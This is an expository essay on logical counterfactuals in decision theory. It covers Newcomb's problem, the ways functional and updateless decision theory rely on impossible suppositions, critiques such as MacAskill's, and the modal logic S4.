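# Logical counterfactuals in decision theory and the objection from the modal logic S4

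## Which decision problems ask what would follow if a mathematical fact were different?

A logical counterfactual is a conditional about what would be so if a logical or mathematical falsehood were true, such as "If 7 had been even, 2 would have divided it." Two decision theories developed since 2009, functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT), rely on such conditionals. Both treat an agent's decision as the output of a mathematical function and have the agent compare what would happen if that function gave different outputs, although it really gives only one. Critics object that the other outputs are impossible in the strictest sense. Mathematical truths are necessary, and in S4, a standard logic of necessity and possibility, whatever is necessary is necessarily necessary. The other outputs therefore occur in no possible world, nor in any world that is possible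 from a possible world.

The need for these conditionals shows up most clearly in a puzzle about two boxes.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent stands before a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already guessed her choice. He put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both.

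Suppose the predictor works by calculation. The agent's deliberation computes a decision function, which is a mathematical function from decision situations to acts. The predictor runs the same function on the same situation, with a 1% chance of error. The stakes and the 99% accuracy come from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017), where dollars stand for utility, the measure of how good an outcome is for the agent.

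The rival theories share one recipe. For each act a, the agent takes every state of the world s (here, "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty"), multiplies its probability by the utility of doing a in that state, and adds up:

U(a) = Σ P(s, supposing a) × u(a, s)

They part over what it means to suppose an act.

Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent supposes an act by imagining that she learns of it. She uses the ordinary conditional probability P(s | a) and picks the act that would be the best news. She should be 99% confident that the box is full if she learns that she one-boxes, and 1% confident if she learns that she two-boxes.

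- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she one-boxes. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first sum, evidently a slip, since they give $990,000 for the same product when they discuss FDT.) An agent who is already certain that she will one-box cannot use this method to calculate the value of two-boxing, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero.

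Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, describes causal decision theory (CDT) as directing agents to acts that causally promote good outcomes, even when those acts are signs of bad outcomes they do not cause. In CDT, supposing an act means changing the act and whatever it causes while holding everything else fixed. The probability of s under this supposition is usually written P(s | do(a)), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor has already left, so nothing the agent does now affects the contents of the opaque box. She must therefore use the same probability p that the box is full when she calculates the expected utility of each act.

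- One box: p × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Two-boxing yields $1,000 more than one-boxing for every value of p. But the predictor has run the same function and got the same answer, so the causal agent almost always finds the opaque box empty and receives $1,000.

Under FDT the agent intervenes on the output of her decision function F, one step before her act. She supposes that F gives the output a in her situation x and changes everything that depends on that output, which gives the probabilities P(s | do(F(x) = a)). Her act depends on it, and so does the prediction, because the predictor also runs F. The box is full with probability 0.99 if F(x) is one-boxing and 0.01 if F(x) is two-boxing. The expected payoffs are again $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so she one-boxes.

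The figures match the evidential ones, so a second puzzle, the smoking lesion, is usually used to show why functions are needed. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of its bearers a fatal cancer, which strikes only 1% of everyone else. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer $1,000,000. If the smokers are exactly the people with the lesion, the evidential sums are the same as in Newcomb's problem, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, and the evidential agent gives up a harmless pleasure to avoid bad news. The functional agent smokes, because the lesion does not compute F and a different output would not change her chance of cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the case contrived, since the agent has to be ignorant of her own desires, and they prefer other examples of the same fault in evidential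 reasoning. Those examples also show that FDT needs an account of what would change if F's output were different, since a correlation between that output and the rest of the world is not enough.

Many philosophers deny that one-boxing is rational. They usually reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that a rational person should not be ashamed of missing a prize for irrationality. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, defends two-boxing even when both boxes are transparent, because it guarantees an extra $1,000, though he accepts that most two-boxers leave poor. The logical difficulty does not depend on that dispute. The causal theorist Kocurek (2024), in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, grants for the sake of argument that one-boxing is rational and still finds the difficulty.

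### One function, one output

The functional agent calculated her figure of $11,000 by supposing that F(x) is two-boxing. But F is a fixed function with a fixed input, and her own comparison goes on to establish that F(x) is one-boxing.

Suppose a function G takes two numbers and returns "one-box" if the first is larger and "two-box" if it is not. Then G(990,000, 11,000) is "one-box". For it to be "two-box", either 990,000 would have to be no larger than 11,000, which is false arithmetic, or the rule would have to be different, in which case the function would no longer be G. The same is true of real decision functions, though they are much more complicated. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this consequence. They write that if a decision function outputs "cooperate" on some input, it does so of logical necessity, and a world where it outputs "defect" on that input is as impossible as a world where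 6288 + 1048 is not 7336.

Asking what would follow if a mathematical fact were different resembles the old problem of choice under determinism. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) start from that problem in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. They ask which actions a deterministic agent in a deterministic environment "could have" taken, given that it will take exactly one. Yudkowsky and Soares use the parallel to defend their own position. They argue that if a causal agent in a deterministic world may imagine acts she won't perform, a functional agent may imagine outputs her function won't give, and neither is more deluded about her control than the other.

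This is a fair reply to the charge of delusion, but the two cases still differ. The past and the laws of nature together rule out the deterministic agent's other act, and either of these might have been different. No comparable fact about F could have been different. A calculator adding 6288 and 1048 might print 3159 if a cosmic ray hit its circuitry, but the sum could not have been 3159. A functional agent has to consider what would follow if the sum were different, whereas a causal agent considers a different printout.

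She also cannot avoid the problem by considering only the possible output, because she has to compare the candidates to find out which one is possible. Every choice between two outputs therefore requires her to make at least one impossible supposition, whichever output she chooses.

Yudkowsky and Soares get the 0.99 and 0.01 in the functional sums by applying Pearl's method to a diagram. One node stands for the output of F, with arrows to the agent's act and to the prediction. They set that node by hand, then recalculate whatever lies downstream. They would prefer a more general operator that takes any logical sentence and returns the scenario in which it is true, but they say it is not clear how to define one. They also have no method for discovering the arrows from observation, which they call perhaps the largest open problem for the theory. The sums therefore show what FDT recommends once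 somebody has supplied the dependencies, but they are not evidence that there is a fact about what would happen if F(x) were different.

### A second case: the twins

The same structure arises without a predictor when two parties reason alike. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two agents who compute the same function sit in separate rooms, and each must cooperate or defect. Soares and Fallenstein give each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0.

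A causal agent assigns a fixed probability p to her twin's cooperating. Cooperation is then worth 2p and defection is worth 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1, so she defects. Her twin does the same, and each gets 1. A functional agent supposes an output of the function she shares with her twin and derives both their acts from it. She gets 2 if the output is "cooperate" and 1 if it is "defect", so she cooperates. Cooperation can still be better if the twins are not perfect copies. Against an opponent who matches her act 90% of the time, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8 and defection is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2.

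Soares and Fallenstein point out an irony in CDT's treatment of the twins. Its expected-utility sum includes cases in which one twin cooperates and the other defects, but two faultless runs of the same deterministic function cannot give different outputs. Decision theory therefore seems to have included impossible scenarios already. A causal theorist can answer that she is supposing a change in one twin's physical action, which is unlikely but possible because a hand might slip, and not a change in the function's output, which is impossible.

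### Possible worlds and the closest-world account

Philosophers draw the contrast between hands and functions using possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way that things could have been. The actual world is one of them; others contain different presidents, or no planets. A statement is necessary if it is true at every possible world, possible if it is true at one or more, and contingent if it is true at some and false at others. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" is contingent, while "6288 + 1048 = 7336" is necessary on the standard view that arithmetic is the same in every world.

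A counterfactual is a conditional about what would be true if some claim, usually a false one, were true. It differs from a conditional about evidence, as an example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If someone tells you she took the $1, you may well conclude she had a reason, perhaps a stranger nearby who was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But suppose she took the $100 and there was no stranger. If she had taken the $1 instead, she would have been $99 poorer.

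Robert Stalnaker (1968) and David Lewis (1973) explained why, in what became the standard theory. On their account, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds at the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, and closeness is overall similarity to the world we start from. (Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties.) A world where the agent takes the $1 and everything else stays much as it was is closer than one with an eccentric stranger added, so the stranger is irrelevant and the agent ends up $99 poorer. The account also fits the causal treatment of Newcomb's problem. The closest worlds where the agent's hand takes one box instead of two share our past, including the prediction, so the contents of the opaque box are the same in those worlds as in ours. Allan Gibbard and William Harper formulated CDT with counterfactuals of this kind in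 1978.

The discussion below distinguishes three terms. An ordinary *counterfactual* has an antecedent that is false but possible, as in "If she had taken the $1 bill, she would have been $99 poorer." A *counterpossible* is a counterfactual whose antecedent is logically, mathematically or metaphysically impossible. One example is "If gold had had 78 protons in its nucleus, jewellers would have charged less for it." On the common view that having 79 protons is part of what it is to be gold, the antecedent is metaphysically impossible, though it breaks no rule of logic or arithmetic. A *logical counterfactual*, which some writers call a "counterlogical", has an antecedent that is logically or mathematically impossible, as in "If F(x) had been two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty."

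On the closest-world account, we evaluate that last sentence at the nearest possible world where F(x) is two-boxing, but there is no such world. The standard theory then counts the conditional as true by default, along with its rival, "the opaque box would have been full", so it doesn't help an agent who needs to know which of the two to believe. Kocurek doubts that she has to suppose anything impossible, since the phrase "the agent's decision function" might refer to different functions at different worlds. FDT's originators, however, mean the particular function that she in fact computes.

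### Where the idea came from

The question that FDT and UDT share first appeared in August 2009 on LessWrong, a discussion site devoted to rationality. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2009) asked the reader to imagine being a program S that receives an input X and must choose an output, and to consider what would follow if S returned Y instead of Z. He called some of the consequences computational, because any program that calls S as a subroutine would receive Y. He called others logical, because a program that calls a different subroutine provably equivalent to S would also behave differently. Dai left the task of working out these consequences to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that he did not describe, and he listed reasoning under mathematical uncertainty as an open problem.

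His proposal became updateless decision theory (UDT). As LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it, an agent who follows UDT adopts the policy, or mapping from observations to acts, that is best according to her prior beliefs. In one of Dai's examples, an agent starts with $100 and a fair coin is flipped. On heads, a predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, he pays her $10,000 if he predicts that she would have handed over the $100 on heads. If the predictor is reliable, the policy of paying leaves her with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while the policy of refusing leaves her with $100 either way. An agent who first sees heads and then compares $0 with $100 refuses, but the updateless agent pays because she judges the policies by her beliefs before the flip. To work out her payoff on tails, she must consider what the predictor would have calculated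 if her function had given the other output on heads, so she needs a logical counterfactual as much as the functional agent does.

Yudkowsky had been working on a similar theory, and Dai's post prompted him to write about it within a week. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, summarized it as the advice to choose as though controlling the logical output of an abstract computation. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky 2010) gave the full treatment. It added nodes to Pearl's causal diagrams for computations whose results the agent does not yet know, and represented the decision-maker as one of those computations. In 2014 Soares and Fallenstein distinguished UDT's choice of whole policies from its use of logical counterfactuals, and judged that no satisfactory formal version of logical counterfactuals existed. FDT followed in 2017 as the successor to the timeless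 theory. Its defenders prefer a version that selects policies, which is very close to UDT, though they mostly write as if FDT selected single acts. A companion paper, *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017), presented the theory to academic philosophers and appeared in a journal in 2020.

Both FDT papers acknowledge that the theory lacks a satisfactory account of counterpossible reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares call this the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT, and Soares and Levinstein write that FDT needs a more developed theory of such conditionals to succeed, unless somebody finds another way to specify it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the difficulty to prove technical rather than philosophical. They observe that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably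 a contradiction. Soares had sounded less confident three years earlier, when he and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic an algorithm would break to output something that it does not output, and what would happen to all the other algorithms. They were not sure that the question was meaningful.

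## What would a logical counterfactual have to be?

Soares and Fallenstein doubted that it means anything to ask what would happen if an algorithm gave an output it does not give. Their doubt is easier to assess if we list what the agent who asks needs from an answer. The problems that FDT and UDT address imply five such requirements.

1. The antecedent may be impossible. The functional agent's method has to work for the outputs that her function cannot give, and it has to keep working once she knows which those are. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, use the example of P = NP, the claim that a computer could quickly solve any problem whose solutions it can quickly check. If P had equalled NP, the encryption that protects the internet would have failed. That seems as true after a proof that P ≠ NP as before it.
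2. Different consequents get different verdicts. "If F(x) had been two-boxing, the opaque box would probably have been empty" has to come out true, and the same sentence with "full" in place of "empty" has to come out false.
3. Only what depends on the function's output changes, and the rest of mathematics stays put. If F(x) had been two-boxing, the prediction would have been different, but 2 + 2 would still have been 4.
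4. The result yields usable expected values. Against an opponent who matches the agent's act 90% of the time, cooperation beat defection by 1.8 to 1.2, but she can't do those sums unless supposing an output gives her the 0.9 and the 0.1.
5. A limited reasoner can work it out. The agent has to finish before she acts, and she cannot begin by computing F(x), because her deliberation is the computation of F(x).

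Not everyone insists on the last of these. Soares and Fallenstein wanted an exact definition of the best decision and accepted that nobody could run the procedure it described. Yudkowsky and Soares are more hopeful about practice. They argue that reasonable heuristics must exist, because people often notice when someone is predicting them and think about how their choices bear on the prediction. They add that a functional agent only needs to know things like how this predictor's prediction would change if her algorithm had a different output, which may be easier than handling counterpossibles in general.

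### What moves with the sum

The requirement that only some things change is the hardest to make precise. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with two calculators of different designs, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that both work out 6288 + 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure what the other shows, although neither machine affects the other. They say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour *subjunctively depends* on that function. Soares and Levinstein similarly say that the functional agent treats all implementations of one function as agreeing, even in scenarios she only imagines, and that the reason for the agreement is logical, not causal.

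Calculators on opposite sides of the universe, one built by humans and one by aliens, would also agree, so the agreement does not require the shared history that calculators on Earth have. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever the calculator displays, her note depends on the display and, through it, on the sum. A coincidence, such as both calculators being pink, does not count as dependence, because if the scribe had bought a green one instead, the one in Tokyo would still have been pink.

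Now suppose that 6288 + 1048 had been 7337. Both displays and the scribe's note would have read 7337, but the calculators would still have been pink. A functional agent wants the same pattern when she supposes a different output of F. Her act and the prediction should change together, as the two displays do, while unrelated facts stay the same.

The example is less clear about the rest of arithmetic, which could not all have stayed the same. If 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, then 6288 + 1049 might have been 7338. In that case a second sum would have changed too, and by the same reasoning so would every larger sum. If 6288 + 1049 had not been 7338, then adding one more to 1048 would no longer have added one to the total.

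The moral philosopher William MacAskill, in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), thinks the change would spread everywhere. In the closest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, he says, either mathematics as a whole is radically different or every mathematical statement is true, because anything follows from a contradiction. Since the laws of nature rely on mathematics, he concludes that this world would contain no atoms, no electrons and nothing of value. If he is right, FDT gives absurd advice. The output F actually gives would lead to an ordinary world and every other output to a worthless one, so an FDT agent would approve of whatever she was going to do anyway. Defenders of FDT therefore need some way to stop the change from spreading this far.

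### A node for the function

The first formal attempt uses Pearl's diagrams, in which each node has a rule that determines its value from the values of the nodes with arrows into it. The agent sets the value of one node, which deletes that node's rule, and then recalculates the nodes downstream. All other nodes keep the values they had.

Soares and Fallenstein apply this to the twins using what they call a logical graph, which is the causal graph with an added node for the algorithm that both players run. Arrows lead from this node to each player's act, so setting it to "cooperate" makes both players cooperate.

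Yudkowsky and Soares treat Newcomb's problem the same way. The agent's model of the world has variables for the outputs of mathematical functions. One variable might stand for 6288 + 1048, and she thinks its value is most likely 7336. Another stands for F(x). She sets F(x) directly to each possible output and follows the arrows in the model to see what would result.

| Node | Rule | With F(x) set to one-boxing | With F(x) set to two-boxing |
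|---|---|---|---|
| Her act | Same as F(x) | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
| Prediction | Same as F(x), with a 1% chance of error | One-boxing (99%) | Two-boxing (99%) |
| Opaque box | Full if the prediction is one-boxing | Full (99%) | Empty (99%) |
| Average payoff | Depends on her act and the box | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 6288 + 1048 | No arrow from F(x) | 7336 | 7336 |

One-boxing has the higher average, so her procedure outputs one-boxing. One variable in her model stands for the output of the procedure that is using the model. This circularity is harmless because she can name that output without knowing its value, and a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene shows how to build data structures that describe themselves.

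One column of the table describes something impossible, but the table contains no contradiction. The definition of F and the arithmetic of her situation together entail that F(x) is one-boxing. But the diagram includes F(x) only as a variable with two permitted values, and setting the variable by hand removes whatever rule used to fix it. The diagram therefore never combines the supposition that F(x) is two-boxing with the facts that rule it out.

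The agent can't avoid even that supposition by asking what would happen if she used a different function, although using a different function is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a variant theory in which the agent's actual function d looks through a list of other functions, works out how well she would do with each, and copies the best. In Newcomb's problem, however, the predictor has predicted the output of d. To make the prediction match her act, she must imagine that everyone who predicts d does so as if d behaved like the function she is considering, which again means supposing that d gives an output it doesn't give.

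The change can also affect things the agent has already seen. Suppose that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor filled the second only if he expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind when she saw it full. The diagram now needs two nodes for her function, one for its output when she sees a full box and one for when she sees an empty box. Looking at the million, she sets the full-box node to two-boxing to evaluate that choice. The prediction changes to match, so in the scenario she imagines, the box is 99% likely to be empty. Two-boxing then averages about $11,000 and one-boxing about $990,000, so she leaves the $1,000 behind.

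MacAskill objects to this feature with a case he calls *Bomb*. An agent may take a box that visibly contains a live bomb or pay $100 for an empty one. A predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, left a note saying that he foresaw her paying and therefore planted the bomb. The functional agent reasons that if her function's output were to take the bomb, he would almost certainly have foreseen it and planted nothing, so she takes it and burns. MacAskill counts this as a refutation of FDT. Abram Demski, who defended FDT in a reply beneath the post, compares the victim to a gambler who loses a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favor and then calls the bet foolish. Both accept what the diagram implies but disagree about whether an agent should act on it.

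### Which arrows to draw

The results in the table follow from its arrows, which a person drew. Some arrows run from a function to physical things, such as a display or a prediction, and others would run from one mathematical fact to another. The two kinds raise different difficulties.

Observation helps us identify arrows from functions to things. We can type hundreds of sums into a calculator and become confident that it computes addition. Soares and Fallenstein still see a difficulty in recognizing the same algorithm in two different machines, especially if somebody has written the second copy in a different programming language or disguised it. That problem is hard, but it is at least about how machines work.

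It is less clear how to draw arrows between mathematical facts. Soares and Fallenstein ask how changing one algorithm's node should affect the nodes of others. An algorithm with the instruction "do what the agent does 80% of the time, and nothing otherwise" clearly depends on the agent's algorithm. But many algorithms correlate with hers without mentioning it, and some people base their decisions on a rough and partly mistaken model of her. Soares and Fallenstein say they want a better notion of how changing one logical fact can affect another.

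An example from Yudkowsky and Soares shows how much turns on this. In their full treatment of the smoking lesion, the lesion works by changing what the agent wants. With the lesion she values smoking at $1,000, and without it she values smoking at minus $1. She doesn't know which preferences she has, so her diagram contains two nodes, one for what FDT outputs with the smoker's preferences and one for what it outputs with the other preferences. Write p for the probability that she has the lesion and q for the probability that FDT outputs smoking when run with the other preferences. If she does have the lesion, the two options come out as follows:

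- Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Smoking wins by p × $1,000. The same q appears in both lines, so setting one node doesn't change the other. Yet both nodes represent outputs of the same procedure on nearly identical inputs. Someone might think that if FDT's output for smokers had been to refrain, it would have been a different sort of procedure, with a different output for non-smokers too. Yudkowsky and Soares draw no arrow between the two nodes, which seems sensible, but the theory doesn't require them to leave it out. In this case, smoking would still win if the nodes were modestly connected.

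The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* that the obvious remedy, letting correlations decide, brings back the fault FDT finds in evidential reasoning. Under this remedy, the agent asks what she should expect of other algorithms on learning that hers outputs a given act. Suppose a gene makes people two-box and the predictor looks only at the gene. Learning that her algorithm one-boxes would then be good news about the gene, although she has no influence over it. Counting only correlations with other algorithms doesn't help. He imagines an algorithm that checks whether someone has a lesion and, if so, both damages her health and makes her more likely to smoke. Her output correlates with that algorithm's output, but giving up smoking is still pointless. So the arrows have to record something other than correlation, and he sees no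 candidate for what that is.

Demski replies that CDT also takes a diagram as given, a point Yudkowsky had already made in his 2010 defence of the timeless theory. Demski wonders which diagram is easier to learn. A robot that repeatedly plays the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself may find it easier to infer that it controls the copy than that the two run on separate computers and are causally independent. Soares and Fallenstein likewise note that a causal diagram needs a single node for the agent's act, while a detailed description of the agent would contain only neurons or transistors.

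The comparison is fair up to a point. Nobody has a complete method for drawing causal diagrams, but people can test individual causal arrows. We can find out whether a switch controls a lamp by flipping the switch, whereas we can't change the value of 6288 + 1048 to see what else changes. Yudkowsky and Soares have no method for finding their own arrows, and they concede that Pearl has one for causal arrows. The robot in Demski's example would learn that its moves always match its copy's, but it would find the same correlation if a gene fixed both players' moves. MacAskill concludes that without an account of these conditionals, FDT is less a theory than a "promissory note".

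### When do two machines run the same algorithm?

MacAskill also doubts that the arrows from functions to physical things have any basis in fact. He describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. The foreign calculator might work out the sum and then output its negative, in which case the two run different algorithms. Or the minus sign might mark positive numbers in that country, in which case they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes here, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how we interpret its symbols. If so, whether a predictor who simulates the agent is running her algorithm also depends on our interpretation, and FDT does not determine what she should do.

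One commenter on his post answers that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that a fixed translation turns one's behaviour into the other's, and that this is all FDT needs. An agent whose output is "two-box" can take account of a simulation whose output is "deux boîtes". She and the simulation also differ in weight, speed and power consumption, but those differences don't affect what is in the box.

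We can strengthen the reply, because MacAskill's two readings agree on everything that matters to a functional agent. If 6288 + 1048 had been 7337, the foreign machine would have shown −7337, whether it computes the sum and negates it or computes the sum and writes positive numbers with a minus sign. The display depends on the sum in the same way whether we call this one algorithm or two. The calculators therefore show that the phrase "same algorithm" is loose, but they don't show that the dependence of the display on the sum is loose.

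MacAskill has a second example, which this reply does not cover. On most accounts of physical computation, a system computes a function if some mapping takes the system's physical states to the steps of the computation, and many such mappings exist. Suppose some process in the American economy happens to match the agent's algorithm under one of them. When she supposes that her algorithm has a different output, she must then suppose a different economy, though the economy has nothing to do with her choice. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account of logical counterfactuals must avoid this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding one.

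We could exclude most of these accidental matches by allowing only simple mappings that people could state in advance. The foreign calculator would still count, because someone can write down "reverse the sign" before seeing any sums, and the rule works for all of them. But someone who already knew F's outputs would usually have to construct a mapping from share prices to the steps of F afterwards, so the mapping would be doing the computing rather than the economy. "Simple" is a matter of degree, though, and a process that matched F under a simple rule by pure luck would still count.

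Exact copies and translated copies are the easier cases. MacAskill points out that a Newcomb problem only needs a predictor who does better than chance, and such a predictor need not model the agent at all. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, he could just check her nationality. Or he could paint the transparent box green because he knows that she finds green things hard to resist. On the natural reading of FDT these are mere correlations, so she should take both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski and several other commenters accept the consequence. If only her nationality determines what is in the box, two-boxing costs her nothing. This is consistent, but it makes FDT's advice depend on how the predictor works, which in many cases an agent would not know.

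A prediction method can fall anywhere between a simulation and a nationality check. MacAskill imagines a physical process that both inclines people to one-box and determines whether the box is full. He then changes it little by little until it is a mind making predictions. At some stage, an agent following functional decision theory switches from two-boxing to one-boxing, and he finds it incredible that a tiny physical change could matter so much. Commenters answered that every rule for choosing the best option switches suddenly. For example, if one hotel's price rises gradually, a traveller will at some point switch to its rival.

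The traveller, however, is almost indifferent when she switches, and the functional agent may not be. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 if there is no arrow from her function to the box, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 if there is an arrow and the predictor is 99% accurate. If the arrow has to be either present or absent, the values jump. Dependence that comes in degrees would remove the jump. Soares and Fallenstein have a diagram of this kind for an opponent who copies the agent 80% of the time, with an extra node for the random element that determines whether he copies her or does the opposite. They stipulate the 80%, but for a predictor with a crude mental sketch of the agent, somebody would have to say how strongly his prediction depends on her function, as distinct from how well the two correlate.

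### Diagrams in metaphysics

Like decision theorists, some metaphysicians put necessary truths into diagrams. They study *grounding*, the relation between two facts when one holds in virtue of the other. In a standard example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists because Socrates does. Jonathan Schaffer, in *Grounding in the Image of Causation* (2016), proposed to represent grounding with the equations and arrows that Pearl uses for causes. Alastair Wilson went further in *Metaphysical Causation* (2018) and argued that grounding is a kind of causation.

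Wilson's view requires counterpossibles. On the usual view, Socrates and the set containing only him exist in exactly the same possible worlds, so we cannot tell from possible worlds alone which depends on which. The diagram has an arrow from Socrates to the set. If we remove Socrates, the set goes too, but if we remove the set directly, Socrates remains. This second scenario is impossible, since it contains Socrates without the set. Wilson nevertheless accepts that the conditional "if the set had not existed, Socrates would still have existed" is true and informative.

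Sam Baron, Mark Colyvan and David Ripley applied a counterfactual approach to North American cicadas that emerge every 13 or 17 years. One explanation of these periods is that prime-numbered cycles help the insects avoid predators with shorter cycles. This seems to imply that if 13 had had 2 and 6 as factors, the cicadas would not have evolved a 13-year cycle. To assess such a conditional, Baron, Colyvan and Ripley change the factors of 13 and keep as much of the rest of arithmetic fixed as they can. Their later paper, *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics* (2020), extends the method to cases where one mathematical fact explains another.

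These projects support the functional agent in one respect, by giving a reason why a change to F(x) should not spread backwards into arithmetic. If the arithmetic explains the output and not the reverse, the arrow runs from arithmetic to F(x). Setting F(x) by hand then leaves the arithmetic unchanged, just as removing the set leaves Socrates in place. MacAskill's empty world, where a single false sum eliminates the atoms, comes from asking what the antecedent entails. The diagram instead represents what the antecedent explains.

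But the metaphysicians have an order of explanation to work from. Nearly everyone agrees, for example, that a set's members come before the set. Definitions give programs a similar order, since a program that calls another depends on it. For mathematical facts in general, the order is often unclear. Given Euclid's other axioms, the parallel postulate is equivalent to the claim that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. A textbook can start from either and derive the other, so it is hard to see which way an arrow between them should point. A predictor's rough model of an agent neither explains the agent's function nor is explained by it, so a theory of grounding doesn't make the arrow between those two any less uncertain.

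### Would a weaker logic be enough?

Another way to stop the spread is to change the rules of inference. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). Suppose that F(x) is two-boxing. Then either F(x) is two-boxing or the opaque box is full. But it is a theorem of arithmetic that F(x) is not two-boxing, so the box is full. The same steps also prove that the box is empty. As Soares and Fallenstein observe, from a purely formal standpoint no counterfactual with a false mathematical antecedent can be more valid than any other. The same problem arises in their second attempt, which replaces the diagram with a search for proofs.

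Paraconsistent logics block explosion, usually by rejecting the step from "A or B" and "not A" to B. An agent who reasoned in one of them could suppose that F(x) is two-boxing without having to accept every sentence. But ordinary arithmetic still leads to a result nearly as bad. If she supposes that 6288 + 1048 is 7337 and keeps the true sum as well, then 7337 equals 7336. Subtracting 7336 from both sides gives 1 = 0, and multiplying by a million gives $1,000,000 = $0, so a full box is worth no more than an empty one. Each step is a substitution of equals or a routine calculation, and paraconsistent logics generally permit both. To prevent this, the agent has to set aside the true sum, and anything else that would let her recover it, while she supposes the false one. She therefore faces the problem of the arrows again, because she needs to know which truths to keep.

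Suppose somebody solved this and found a logic that licensed exactly the conditionals FDT's defenders accept. They would have chosen its rules to fit the clear cases, such as the twins and the predictor who runs a perfect simulation. Many other sets of rules would fit those cases too, but give different results for the predictor who has only a crude sketch. To choose among them, we need to know what makes a logical counterfactual true, which rules of inference alone don't tell us. Only then can a rule be right or wrong about a case that nobody has judged in advance.

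Yudkowsky and Soares might reply that an agent doesn't need her counterfactuals to be true. They describe the scenarios she imagines as tools, like notes on scratch paper, rather than worlds that exist outside her mind. Demski suggests that logical counterfactuals may be subjective in the way that probabilities are for Bayesians, who let each agent start with her own. He admits that the extra indeterminacy is still a drawback, and it is a serious one if nothing constrains the arrows. An agent who drew an arrow from her decision function to her lesion would give up smoking for no benefit, and FDT's defenders could not tell her that she had made a mistake. They do think she has made one, so they need a standard for getting these conditionals right, whether or not that standard describes another world. The closest-world account provides a standard for ordinary counterfactuals, but not for logical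 ones.

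## How does the objection from S4 run, and what does S4 contribute to it?

Critics who appeal to S4 think there can be no standard for logical counterfactuals, because a different output of F is impossible and would have been impossible however things had gone. But S4 combines several principles, and the argument relies little on the one that distinguishes S4 from weaker logics.

### What S4 is

Modal logic adds the symbols □ and ◊ to propositional logic. □P means that P is necessary, and ◊P means that P is possible, i.e. that ¬P is not necessary. The American logician C. I. Lewis numbered five systems for reasoning about necessity, S1 to S5. Modern textbooks build S4 from propositional logic by adding three axioms, which hold for all sentences P and Q, and one rule.

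- **K:** □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). If P necessarily implies Q, and P is necessary, then Q is necessary.
- **T:** □P → P. What is necessary is true.
- **4:** □P → □□P. What is necessary is necessarily necessary. Equivalently, ◊◊P → ◊P: what is possibly possible is possible.
- **Necessitation:** if P is a theorem, so is □P.

The plain arrow is the material conditional. P → Q is false if P is true and Q is false, and true otherwise.

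Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not make "It is raining" necessary even when it is true. The philosopher Timothy Williamson points out in *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* (2017) that in some languages the rule fails even for logical truths. In a language that contains the word "actually", "If it is raining, it is actually raining" is a logical truth, but it is not necessary, because it might have rained in circumstances other than the actual ones. Statements about what F outputs contain no such word, so this exception does not help the functional agent.

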